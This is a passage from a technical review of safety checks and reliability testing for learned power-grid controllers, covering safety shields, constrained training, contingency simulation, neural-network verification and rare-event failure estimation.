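The graph network had similar results on familiar and unfamiliar outages, but the two unfamiliar ones happened to be easier, and the grid survived them more often even without a controller. It is fairer to compare graph networks that had trained on these two outages with those that had not. Without any simulation, the first group completed 92.7% of days and the second 88.0%.

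On unfamiliar outages, the standard network chose a different action from the search program almost two thirds of the time, but it still completed 84% of the days. Several actions will often relieve the same overload, so a different choice is not necessarily a mistake. De Jong and colleagues also suggest that many of the unusual states come from a few difficult days, so the errors are concentrated on those days.

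Simulating an action before carrying it out reduced the failures. In the simplest version, the controller did nothing if the simulation showed a line above its limit. This raised the graph network's result on unfamiliar outages from 88.0 to 91.5%. A decision took about 16 milliseconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the N-1 search. Handing control to the N-1 search whenever a line exceeded its limit worked better still. This combination also outperformed the N-1 search alone, possibly because the networks were trained only on days that the search programs completed.

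However, simulation did not make up for a lack of training on the outages. With N-1 search as a backup, networks that had trained on the two outages failed on 1.5% of days, compared with 4.6% for networks that had not. The test covered two single-line outages on a grid with 20 lines, which has 190 possible pairs of lines, and the opponent always left at least an hour between outages.

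## Can a safety check around the controller rule out harmful actions?

A safety check can rule out an action if a simulation predicts harm, but only for the outages and the period that the simulation covers. This kind of check, called a safety shield, sits outside the learned policy and blocks or replaces any proposed action that it predicts would break a limit. Designers can also discourage harmful actions during training, by penalising them in the reward or by training the policy under explicit limits, but neither method blocks actions once the controller is running.

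### Penalties in the reward

Most designers rely on penalties. For switching controllers in RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues used the reward

$$R = 0.1\,R_{survive} + 0.3\,R_{overload} + 0.3\,R_{cost}$$

The overload term puts a price on overloads but doesn't forbid them.

Suppose an action earns 1 point more than the safest alternative but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout. If the penalty for a blackout is 500 points, the expected loss is half a point, and a policy that maximises expected reward will choose the action. A penalty of 2,000 points would reverse the choice, provided the policy has learned how likely the blackout is, which would require trying the action thousands of times in training. Heavier penalties can also worsen performance. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, a simple survival reward worked better than rewards that penalised line outages.

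### Limits imposed during training

Constrained training replaces the fixed price with one that rises until the controller respects a limit. The algorithm works with the expression

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_{C_i} - \tau_i)$$

which is called a Lagrangian. $J_R$ is the expected reward, $V_{C_i}$ is the expected total of some unwanted cost, $\tau_i$ is the limit on that cost, and $\lambda_i$ is its current price. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$. It also raises each λ while the cost is over its limit and lowers it towards zero while the cost is under. For example, if the cost is 80, the limit is 50 and λ is 0.1, the policy loses 3 points. If each update adds 0.01 to λ for every unit of excess, λ rises to 0.4 and the same behaviour now loses 12 points.

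Marchesini and colleagues define two costs for RL2Grid. One covers load shedding and islanding:

$$C_{LSI}(t) = \mathbb{1}(P_G < P_D) + \mathbb{1}(N_{islands} > 0)$$

Each term is 1 if its condition holds at step t and 0 otherwise, so the cost rises when generation falls short of demand or part of the grid separates. The other cost counts the overloaded lines at each step, plus those that have tripped from overload. Under Grid2Op's default rules, a line that is overloaded for two steps, trips, and stays out for ten steps adds about 12 to this total.

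The main text of RL2Grid sets the limit on load shedding and islanding at 0. The appendix gives 50 for this limit and 0 for the limit on overloads, but these two values are probably swapped. A run ends at the first load shedding or islanding, so the total counted against that limit can never exceed 2, and a limit of 50 would have no effect. A limit of 50 on overloads would allow about four tripped lines a month.

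On the 14-substation grid, ordinary PPO with 50 switching actions kept the grid running for 74% of the month. The constrained version of PPO, with the same actions, did not learn to control the grid effectively and often exceeded its limits. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained controllers. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made it harder to learn to run the grid at all, and a controller that runs the grid badly will overload lines however large the penalty. Another possible cause is that overloads stop accumulating when the grid collapses, so an early collapse can keep the total down. Peter and Korkali found a similar effect when they trained a controller to minimise cascading failures.

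This result comes from one algorithm on one small grid, with at most 48 hours of training per run, so it doesn't show that constrained training cannot work. But even a successful run would guarantee little, because the limit applies to an average. Nine months without an overload and one month with a cost of 500 still average 50. The average also covers only conditions like those in training. Real grid limits apply at every moment, as Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge, but existing algorithms handle limits on a total more easily.

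### Simulating each action first

A shield separately checks each action the policy proposes by simulating the next state of the grid. The controller carries out the action only if every line stays below a set loading in the simulation. Otherwise it substitutes another action, usually "do nothing." The simplest check de Jong and colleagues added to their graph network was a shield like this, and it modestly reduced failures.

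Malik (2026) reports a much larger benefit in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. Malik trained policies with PPO on a 14-substation grid and tested them in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps (just under 17 hours), each with forced line outages. In the "hierarchical" version, a high-level policy chooses from a short list of abstract actions and a lower layer checks the choice by simulation.

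| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Even with the shield, the ordinary policy reached an average peak loading of 114%, well over the limit, although Malik describes the shield as enforcing safety regardless of how good the policy is. A forced outage can overload a line by itself, and blocking the controller's next action doesn't undo the overload.

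The shield also cannot explain much of the hierarchical policy's success, since it blocked only about five actions across all 20 episodes. Malik did not test the hierarchical policy without a shield under forced outages, or report how long the grid lasted if nobody acted. The missing do-nothing result matters because, according to the appendix, the controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing, so most of its possible actions weakened a grid that had already lost a line.

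Without forced outages, Malik's plain policy lasted an average of 164 steps. Uncontrolled grids of the same size lasted an average of about 850 steps in tests by Zetto and colleagues and about 1,700 in tests by van der Sar and colleagues. The scenarios were different, but the shield seems likely to have helped mainly by stopping a poor policy from acting.

On a larger grid, every version of the controller lasted all 200 steps. Average peak loading was 88% for the plain policy and 87% for the hierarchical policy with a shield. This test provides almost no evidence that either the hierarchy or the shield helps.

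The preprint is also unfinished. It still contains a note to the author that two figures "should be replaced with the chart images you already have". The main text allows loadings up to 100% and describes a search for the nearest safe action, while the appendix gives a limit of 98% and replaces blocked actions with inaction. The preprint describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another. Malik doesn't explain how a network with one output for each action on the small grid could control a larger one without retraining. The results are too weak to support the claim that this design makes learned controllers safe.

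### What a one-step check misses

In the earlier example, four lines supply a city and one is already out of service. The other three are at 95% of their limits, so a shield with a 98% limit allows the controller's action. If another line then fails, the last two rise to 143% of their limits. The shield allowed the action even though the grid was not N-1 secure, because it never simulated the loss of a line.

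Replacing a blocked action with no action doesn't help once a line is overloaded. Suppose a switching action would bring the two remaining lines down from 143% to 105% of their limits. The shield blocks it because 105% is still too high, and both lines stay at 143%. A better rule would compare the action with doing nothing and accept it if it reduced the overload. Grid2Op would trip the lines as quickly at 105% as at 143%, but a second action might remove the rest of the overload before then.

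Some harm also occurs after the next step. A layout that suits the grid at 05:00 may leave too little capacity for the morning peak, and the controller may need several steps to undo it. Malik cites delayed overloads as a reason to simulate further ahead.

Errors in the simulator or its data can also make the check wrong. If forecast demand is 5% too low, a line predicted to reach 97% of its limit may reach 102%. If the control room has the wrong status for a line, as happened in Ohio in 2003, the check simulates the wrong grid. A check on line loadings alone would miss a rise in voltage like the one in Spain in 2025.

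### Testing each action against further outages

A stronger check simulates each action together with the loss of each line. The search program in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) scores an action a by its worst case,

$$\rho^{N-1}(a) = \max_{\ell}\; \rho^{max}(a, \ell)$$

where $\rho^{max}(a,\ell)$ is the highest line loading after the action and the loss of line ℓ. The program first discards actions that would put the grid at risk even without a loss, then chooses the one with the lowest score. If no action is acceptable, it chooses the one that gives the lowest loading with no further outage. In de Jong and colleagues' tests on 14 substations, this kind of search clearly outperformed a greedy one.

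The gain was smaller on a grid with 118 substations. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network to rank switching actions and simulated its top ten against single-line outages. The average competition score rose from 43.84 to 44.43, but the median score fell slightly. Scores varied by more than 3 points between the 20 sets of random conditions, so the rise in the average could easily be due to chance. Median survival rose from 1,293 to 1,299 of 2,016 steps. Another measure, which takes the median for each scenario before combining them, rose more clearly, from 1,479 to 1,566 steps.

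The check by Hassouna and colleagues has two limitations. It omits one line because losing that line always leads to a cascade within three steps. Also, if all ten actions leave a possible overload after a single further loss, the controller chooses among them by the line loadings expected with no further loss. The check therefore stops protecting against further outages when the grid is under the most stress. In the four-line example, it would detect the danger, but switching those lines could not remove it. That would require cutting the transfer by 180 MW.

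The computing time depends on how many outages and steps the check covers. The table shows the time needed to check ten candidate actions on a grid with 186 lines, at Grid2Op's reported speed of 1,220 simulations per second. The guarantees hold only if the grid model and forecasts are accurate.

| Check | Simulations | Time | What an action that passes guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, no outage | 10 | 0.01 seconds | No overload at the next step if nothing fails |
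| Next step, any single loss | 1,860 | 1.5 seconds | No overload after any one line fails |
| Next step, any pair of losses | 172,050 | 2.4 minutes | No overload after any two lines fail |
| Next step, any three losses | 10.6 million | 2.4 hours | No overload after any three lines fail |
| Next hour, no outages or further actions | 120 | 0.1 seconds | No overload within the hour if nothing fails |
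| Two steps, with up to one loss and a choice of ten actions at each | 3.5 million | 48 minutes | A second action is available that copes with the first loss and prepares for another |

Designers can avoid some of this work by removing dangerous layouts in advance, as with the earlier rule that every busbar in use must have at least two lines. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses such a filter. The filter adds no computation during operation, but it doesn't prevent overloads. A filter that examines one substation at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. If two parallel lines join two substations and both substations move these lines to a separate busbar, each of those busbars has two lines, but the two busbars together form an island.

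Faster calculations make more thorough checks possible. Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, use graphics processors and distribution factors to avoid solving the whole network again for every outage. For a set O of lines that fail together, the change in flow on the remaining lines is

$$\Delta f = P_{:O}\,(I - P_{OO})^{-1} f_O$$

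Here $f_O$ lists the flows on the failed lines before the outage, and I is the identity matrix. For each failed line, $P_{:O}$ gives the share of a transfer between that line's ends that every line would carry, and $P_{OO}$ contains only the shares for the failed lines. With two failures, the matrix to invert is only 2 × 2. If two of four identical lines fail while each carries 150 MW, the formula adds 150 MW to each survivor, bringing its flow to the correct 300 MW.

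Westerbeck and colleagues report billions of flow calculations per second. If a program could run one billion per second on this task, it could test all 72,461 switching actions on a 118-substation grid against every pair of line losses in just over a second, and against every triple in about 76 seconds. But these are DC calculations, which omit voltage magnitudes and are somewhat less accurate. A program could use them to reject bad actions quickly, then check the remaining ones with the full equations.

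*Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) describes a compromise that takes voltage into account. It reports calculating more than a million power flows per second on grids with several thousand buses. Testing hundreds of thousands of layouts against each single outage takes hundreds of millions of power flows, or several minutes at that speed.

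*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program built at the Belgian grid company Elia Group that uses both stages, though without a learned policy. The program changes layouts at random and evaluates tens of thousands per second with DC calculations. Its outage list includes some multiple losses, such as the collapse of a pylon. It then checks a selection of the best layouts with full AC calculations. The whole process takes less than 15 minutes.

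This program leaves dynamic stability and short-circuit currents for operators to check, because calculating them for so many layouts would take too long. Westerbeck and colleagues also treat line limits as targets at this stage and expect operators to remove any remaining overloads through redispatch. A recommended layout is therefore not necessarily N-1 secure on its own.

### Simulating several steps ahead

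The way to look further ahead that takes the least computation is to simulate one action followed by inaction. This can reveal a delayed overload, but it may also reject a good action that needs a second one to complete it. Zetto and colleagues tested tree search, which also tries further actions. The number of sequences grows quickly, since ten choices at each of six steps give a million. Adding possible outages at every step makes an exhaustive search impractical.

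*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a trade-off in which simulating more actions improves safety but slows the decision. Its controller uses a learned estimate of the overload risk after each action to shorten the list of candidates and adjust the policy's preferences among them. If the policy gives one action a probability of 0.6 and the risk estimate gives it a weight of 0.1, the combined score is 0.06. An action with a probability of 0.2 and a weight of 0.7 scores 0.14 and ranks higher. Shortening the list reduces the number of simulations, but if the risk estimate wrongly excludes the only safe action, simulating the remaining candidates will not recover it.

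Even a complete search would guarantee safety only for the futures it simulated. Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine are less accurate the further ahead they look, so a six-hour simulation may be less reliable than a five-minute one, although it covers more of the ways an action can fail.

### Adjusting an unsafe action

A shield can also change an unsafe action as little as possible instead of blocking it. For redispatch, an optimisation program solves

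$$\min_a\; \lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the grid's limits}$$

where ã is the policy's proposed change in generator output and a is the change the controller will carry out. Suppose a line carries 200 of its 210 MW, and half of any extra output from a certain generator flows over it. If the policy asks for 40 MW more from that generator, the line would carry 220 MW. The program reduces the request to 20 MW and, if the missing 20 MW is still needed, takes it from a generator elsewhere.

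With the linear DC equations, a standard solver can find the nearest permitted change or prove that none exists. If none exists, the controller has to shed load or accept a temporary overload. The guarantee covers only the limits the designers included, and it holds only in their approximate model. To make the adjusted action N-1 secure on a grid with 186 lines, the designers must add 34,410 limits, one for each surviving line after each loss. Protecting against every pair of losses takes about 3.2 million. In the four-line example with one line out, a solver with the N-1 limits would find the necessary 180 MW cut if generators in the city could make up the difference quickly enough.

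Switching is harder because a line is either open or closed. Westerbeck and colleagues note that optimising a grid's topology is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the grid grows. Checking a list of candidate switching actions is usually more practical than searching for the nearest safe one.

### Proving limits on a neural network

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied it to neural networks that approximate AC optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. Their verification covered every combination of demands in which each customer load is between 60 and 100% of its nominal value.

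The verification tool puts a straight line above and below each nonlinear function in the network, then combines these lines to bound the final output. If the bounds lie within a grid limit, no input in the range can violate that limit. If the bounds extend past the limit, an input may violate it, or the bounds may be too loose. The tool can split the inputs and the network's operations into smaller cases to find out, but this takes time.

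Giraud and colleagues also trained some networks to reduce these worst-case bounds. The table shows how far the networks' predicted voltages went beyond their limits, as a percentage of the nominal voltage. The first two result columns give the largest violation in 5,000 samples, and the last two give upper bounds on the violation over the whole input range.

| Grid | Sampled, standard training | Sampled, trained on bounds | Proved maximum, standard training | Proved maximum, trained on bounds |
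|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 3% | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 13% | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 1% | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the sampled and proved values. A bound of 5,300% means only that the tool could not, in the time allowed, rule out the network producing such a voltage. Training on the bounds made the guarantees much tighter, but a possible violation of 35% is still too large for a real grid. Spain's upper limit, for example, is less than 9% above the nominal voltage. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound might need to be reduced further before wide use.

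The best result was for line flows on the 57-bus grid, where the tool proved that the predicted voltages would never imply an overload. But these voltages do not exactly reproduce the demand that the network received. The mismatch in active power at individual loads averaged 1.6% on the 57-bus grid and about 15% on the 793-bus grid. The proof therefore applies to a predicted state that differs from the real grid's state.

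Giraud's team also tested networks that set only generator output and voltage and leave the remaining voltages and flows to an ordinary power flow calculation. These networks meet demand exactly, but the tool cannot verify the line flows because it cannot trace bounds through the solver's repeated calculations. Designers can easily clamp a generator setting to its permitted range, but other generators then have to make up the difference, which changes the line flows again.

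None of these proofs covers an N-k contingency. The networks receive only demand as input, so they would choose the same settings with two lines missing. A network meant to handle outages would also need to be trained and verified on grids with missing lines. Each worst-case search on the 118-bus grid had a time limit of 100 seconds. If every search ran to the limit, even one search for each of the grid's 17,205 pairs of lines would take about 20 days on one machine.

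Verification may be more useful over a narrow range of conditions. When Giraud and colleagues reduced the range of demand, the proved violations in generator output and voltage fell to nearly zero for the neural networks that leave the rest to a power flow calculation. An operator could in principle verify only the conditions expected in the next hour, but would have to repeat the verification whenever the forecast or grid layout changed. The proofs also cover only one moment at a time and do not yet include limits on how fast generators can change their output.

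## How much testing would show that a controller is reliable in rare events?

If a controller completed 2,995 independent simulated months without a collapse, testers could be 95% confident that it would fail in at most one such month in 1,000. At Grid2Op's reported speed, simulating those months would take about five and a half hours, plus the controller's own computing time. But few of the months would contain a dangerous combination of outages, and the simulator's errors would affect all of them. To learn about rare events, testers have to search for dangerous combinations deliberately and check the simulator separately.

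### What an average hides

The best controller that Zetto and colleagues tested on 14 substations survived an average of 7,937 of the 8,064 steps in a month, a loss of 127 steps. If every failed run had collapsed halfway through the month, each would have lost 4,032 steps, and about 3 runs in 100 would have had to fail to produce that average.

The real share was probably higher, because Zetto and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 515 steps. If the lost steps have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the share of runs that fail must be at least

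$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

which comes to 5.7%. (This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over four training runs.) Neither percentage predicts how often a real grid would collapse. Designers deliberately stress the test grids, and this one collapsed within three days on average when nobody controlled it.

Two very different controllers can lose the same number of steps on average. One might collapse about 11 hours before the end of every month, losing 127 steps each time, while the other completes most months but collapses at the first step in one month out of 63. The share of runs completed distinguishes them. Van der Sar and colleagues report both measures, and their basic PPO controller survived 87% of the steps but completed only 79% of the scenarios.

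### How many trials are enough

If a controller fails in a share p of trials, it completes n independent trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large n this is close to 3/n. A single failure raises the limit by more than half.

| Independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | If one fails |
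|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Malik's hierarchical policy with a shield completed all 20 of its test episodes, so the first row applies. Each episode lasted only 200 steps, about one-fortieth of a month. A controller with a 13.9% chance of failing in each 200-step period could still complete all 20 episodes, but it would complete a month only about once in 400 attempts.

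A good controller can also fail a strict test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 299 trials in a row only 22% of the time. Testers can instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which also shows 99% success, but they must choose this rule before seeing the results.

When some trials fail, testers need a confidence interval for the failure rate. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that combines optimisation with short simulations and has no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a 118-substation grid in a 2026 L2RPN challenge. If the scenarios were independent, the confidence interval for its failure rate would be 6 to 14%.

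Much narrower intervals take many more runs. Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) used about 100,000 simulations to estimate how often a controller at RTE prevents overloads, and placed the success rate between 90.2 and 90.7% (*Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies*). The test was only a demonstration, on a five-line network with made-up controller actions.

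All of these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a tester takes ten weeks of weather and demand and runs each 30 times with different random line losses. If one run of a week collapses, the others are more likely to collapse too. With m trials per group and a correlation of r between trials in the same group, n trials are worth roughly

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. If r is 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44. A perfect record would then leave a failure rate of up to 6.6%, not 1%.

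Trials in a single season are weaker evidence than trials spread over the year, because the controller is never tested on the demand and weather of other seasons. A thousand months of testing on one grid are evidence only about that grid. Testing one trained policy many times is also weak evidence about the training method, which might produce a much worse policy from another random start. If a designer trains four policies and all of them pass, the chance that the next one fails could be as high as 53%.

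### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Testers can try every set of k lost lines when k is small. The 186-line grid has 17,205 pairs, and simulating an hour of operation after each takes about three minutes in total at Grid2Op's reported speed. The triples take about three hours. Repeating the test of pairs at 100 operating points would take under five hours, but nearly a year on one processor if the controller spent 1.5 seconds on each decision. Enumeration gives the exact share of sets that the controller survives in the simulator, but only for the operating points and set sizes tested.

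Testers can also lose information from an enumeration by averaging the results. *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (2025) covers all sets of k lines but combines the results into overall figures for steps survived, reward and cascading failures, which do not show the sets on which the controller failed. Its opponent then attacks heavily loaded lines, as Peter and Korkali's does, so the figures also mix the effects of the first outage with those of later attacks.

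Random sampling works for any number of lines but spends most of its runs on harmless cases. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs, according to Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate:

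$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F_k\,\frac{p(x_k)}{q(x_k)}$$

Here $F_k$ is 1 if run k fails and 0 otherwise, p is the real probability of the conditions $x_k$, and q is the probability with which the tester drew them.

Suppose one day in 1,000 is stormy, and a controller fails on 20% of stormy days and never on calm ones. Its true failure rate is 1 day in 5,000. A random sample of 10,000 days would contain about ten stormy days and two failures, too few for a good estimate. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 days stormy, the controller fails on about 1,000 of them. Storms are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. This gives the correct rate of about 2 in 10,000, and the typical error of the estimate falls from about 70% of the true rate to 3%.

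The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the tester is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected weakness also makes the controller fail on one calm day in 5,000, doubling its true failure rate. A sample of 5,000 calm days has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. In that case, the tester would report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

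Almada and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a brief line fault leads to overloads elsewhere on a 240-bus model of the western North American grid, without a learned controller. For overloads lasting more than ten seconds in total, importance sampling gave a probability of 0.27% and plain sampling gave 0.29%. Importance sampling took half as long, but its final estimate used about half as many runs, so the two estimates may not be equally precise. For overloads of any length, which were about 20 times more common, importance sampling took a fifth as long as plain sampling. The time saving was smaller for the rarer event, even though the method is meant for rare events.

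Splitting breaks a rare failure into more common stages. A tester might run 1,000 simulations and find that 100 reach a first overload. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those 100 states, and 50 of them lose three lines. Of 1,000 further runs from those 50 states, 20 collapse. The estimated probability of collapse is

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000}\times\frac{50}{1{,}000}\times\frac{20}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

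after 3,000 runs. With plain sampling, 3,000 runs would most likely have produced no collapse. *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) recommends both splitting and importance sampling for cascades, because plain sampling can take too long.

Splitting works only if something random happens after each copy is made. A standard Grid2Op scenario fixes demand and generation in advance, so if the outages are also fixed and the controller is deterministic, every copy would repeat the same run. The grid must also pass through the stages on its way to failure. Stages defined by line overloads would not help with a blackout like Spain's, in which the voltage rose, or with a collapse that happens in a single step.

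A prediction that takes little compute can also reduce the number of simulator runs needed. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, trained a classifier to predict outages from temperature and load forecasts, so the more compute-intensive simulator only has to estimate the classifier's average error. Planning reserves with this method's 95% confidence limit, rather than the best estimate from plain sampling, cut city-wide blackout days by a third. The comparison changed both the sampling method and the use of a limit, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Using the limit is still sensible, because a best estimate from a few runs is often zero.

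Adversarial search looks for the worst case, however unlikely. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) describes the search for the k line losses that force the most load shedding. It cites earlier work that narrowed the four-line sets on the 118-bus grid to about 0.14% of the total, or around 68,000, without losing the worst one. That is few enough to simulate. However, this search assumes the best possible response to each outage, so it may miss the worst set for a particular controller if a better controller would survive that set easily.

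Testers can avoid this problem by searching for outages that make the controller fail. Pan and colleagues' trained adversary, for example, caused blackouts far sooner than random line losses did. The worst possible damage is at least as bad as the worst the search finds. If the search finds nothing, the controller may be robust or the search may have been too weak, so a report should describe how thoroughly the tester searched.

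### Which failures should count most

Once testers know which outage sets a controller fails on, they have to decide how much each failure matters. They can count all sets equally, weight them by probability, or calculate the expected unserved energy,

$$R = \sum_i p_i\,f_i\,E_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often set i occurs in a year, $f_i$ is the chance that the controller fails on it, and $E_i$ is the energy that customers then go without.

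Suppose a test covers 1,000 outage sets. Ten are pairs of lines on shared towers. Each pair is lost about once in ten years, and if the controller fails, 500 MWh of demand goes unserved. Another 989 are pairs of unrelated lines. Each pair is lost about once in 10,000 years, and a failure leaves 100,000 MWh unserved. The last is a whole corridor, which is lost once in 50 years, and a failure leaves 200,000 MWh unserved. The table compares three imaginary controllers.

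| Controller | Fails on | Share of sets failed | Failures per year | Expected unserved energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten shared-tower pairs | 1% | 1 | 500 MWh |
| B | 100 of the unrelated pairs | 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 MWh |
| C | The corridor | 0.1% | 0.02 | 4,000 MWh |

Controller C is best if every set counts equally, B if sets are weighted by probability, and A if controllers are ranked by unserved energy. An operator would still hesitate to choose A, because it causes a local power cut every year. The ranking by energy also depends on uncertain figures. If the corridor fails once in 500 years instead of once in 50, C's expected loss falls to 400 MWh, the lowest of the three.

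Equal weighting suits a search for weak points because it needs no estimates of probability. Unserved energy is the most relevant measure for deciding whether to use a controller, but testers should show how the ranking changes under different assumptions. They also need a simulator that can represent a partial blackout, which Grid2Op does not do by default.

Weighting by cost also affects who loses power. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) compares the N-1 rule with a limit on the severity of outages in a two-area grid. It assumes that corrective actions fail 20% of the time, a possibility that the N-1 rule ignores. The severity limit reduced the worst consequences, but it also confined power cuts to the area where they cost less. An operator might not want to make that choice, or might not be allowed to.

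### Errors that more runs do not reduce

If a simulator's failure rate p differs from the real rate by b, the typical squared error of an estimate from n independent runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Houdouin and Saludjian, both at RTE, illustrate this with a case where they knew the right answer.

Houdouin and Saludjian (2025), in *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, tested a controller that uses optimisation rather than a learned policy to limit wind and solar output in a part of Burgundy with 15 power lines. It always prevented overloads in their simple simulator, so its true failure rate there was zero. They then replaced most of the simulations with a fast statistical model and estimated the failure rate from 2,000 scenarios in three ways.

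| Way of building the fast model | Scenarios simulated in full | Estimated failure rate | Scenarios misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the simulations evenly | 6.5% | 8.1% ± 1.2% | 12.80% |
| Choose informative simulations | 6.5% | 0.9% ± 0.4% | 4.65% |
| Simulate more while the model is new | 10.3% | 0.3% ± 0.1% | 0.34% |

None of the three ranges includes zero. The fast model assumes that line flows vary smoothly with wind and solar output, but the controller cuts output abruptly at the limit. If the first simulations all fall below that limit, the model predicts that flows will keep rising, and its reported uncertainty is so low that the simulations that would correct it are skipped. The first range is about as wide as a sample of 2,000 would produce, with no allowance for errors in the model. Using a hundred times as many predictions would narrow it to about ±0.12% around the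 same wrong value.

The zero failures are also partly due to the simulator. Houdouin and Saludjian tested the controller with the same flow equations it used to calculate its actions, so it could hardly fail. On a real grid, its model would be wrong to some degree.

Errors in the rules of a test can also favour a controller. In the challenge that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if any line it can attack there is already out of service. One of their policies therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region. They state that this depends on the benchmark's rule. A storm could still hit a region with a disconnected line, and the disconnection leaves less capacity for the next failure. More runs against the same opponent would only give a more precise estimate of a score that includes this artificial advantage.

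To estimate errors of this kind, testers have to change the simulator. They could vary the time before an overloaded line trips, replace the opponent, or rerun the failures and near-failures in a dynamic simulator. Average accuracy in the fast simulator is not enough. Almada and colleagues' fast model had a mean error of about 10% on faulted lines that they had not used to calibrate it. They warn that this does not establish the accuracy of their overload probabilities, because a small error near a limit can turn a safe case into a failure.

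### What a test report should contain

Several papers from 2026 include answers to the AI4PowerGrids checklist. Its items include statistics on violations of physical limits as well as average errors, and a test on a grid or operating conditions absent from training. In response, *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* reports the largest power mismatch at any bus, and *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) keeps the cases in which a solver found no solution. These are good rules for controllers too, but a report on a controller that has to handle multiple outages needs more.

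A test report should list the failures for each outage set, or at least separately for each number of simultaneous outages (k) and each common cause, with the number of independent trials in each case. It should also name every outage left out of the test. Hassouna and colleagues omitted one line from their N-1 check. Omitting that line would remove 185 pairs from a test of double outages and 17,020 sets from a test of triple outages, and many of these are probably among the most dangerous. The report should list those cases as failures, perhaps with a note that no known action prevents them.

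The report should describe the worst cases in enough detail for others to rerun them, including the energy lost and the trip rules used. It should also give the length of each run and confirm that the test scenarios were not used in training. Even careful papers can be unclear on this last point. Zetto and colleagues call their test scenarios held out in the text but training scenarios in a caption.

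Every result should be compared with doing nothing and with an optimiser or search program on the same cases. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) tested a controller in Grid2Op after the loss of one or two lines. The controller uses a neural network to predict the next five steps after each possible redispatch or reconnection. The grid collapsed in 53.3% of cases with no action, 12.2% with the controller, and 11.1% with a reference based on the simulator. These percentages are consistent with 48, 11 and 10 collapses in 90 test cases. If that was the sample size, the controller clearly helped, but its true failure rate could be from 7 to 21%, and the test was too small to show whether the controller and the reference differ in performance.

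Such totals do not show how often the controller caused a collapse. If there were 90 cases, the controller might have saved 37 grids and harmed none. Or it might have saved all 48 that would otherwise have collapsed and brought down 11 that would have survived. To find out, testers can run each case with and without the controller, keeping demand and outages the same. They should then report how many grids survived only without the controller.

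Liu and Tian already use a similar method to create training data. They return the simulator to the same state, try different first actions, and record whether each redispatch improves or worsens the highest line loading. This measures the harm from a single action. A test of the whole controller would have to let it act throughout the run, because a series of individually harmless actions can still leave the grid in a dangerous layout.

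If the controller has a safety shield, the report should also count the actions the shield blocked. *FLARE* (2026), a test of language models that restore power on local distribution networks, lists 15,706 blocked proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. Most of the blocks were therefore correct, but safety depended heavily on the shield. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for tests with rare events, faulty measurements and failed solvers to measure the risk that remains after the safety filter. If a shield simulates each action, testers should include cases in which it has neither accurate measurements nor a working solver.

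## How close are learned controllers to the control room, and what rules apply?

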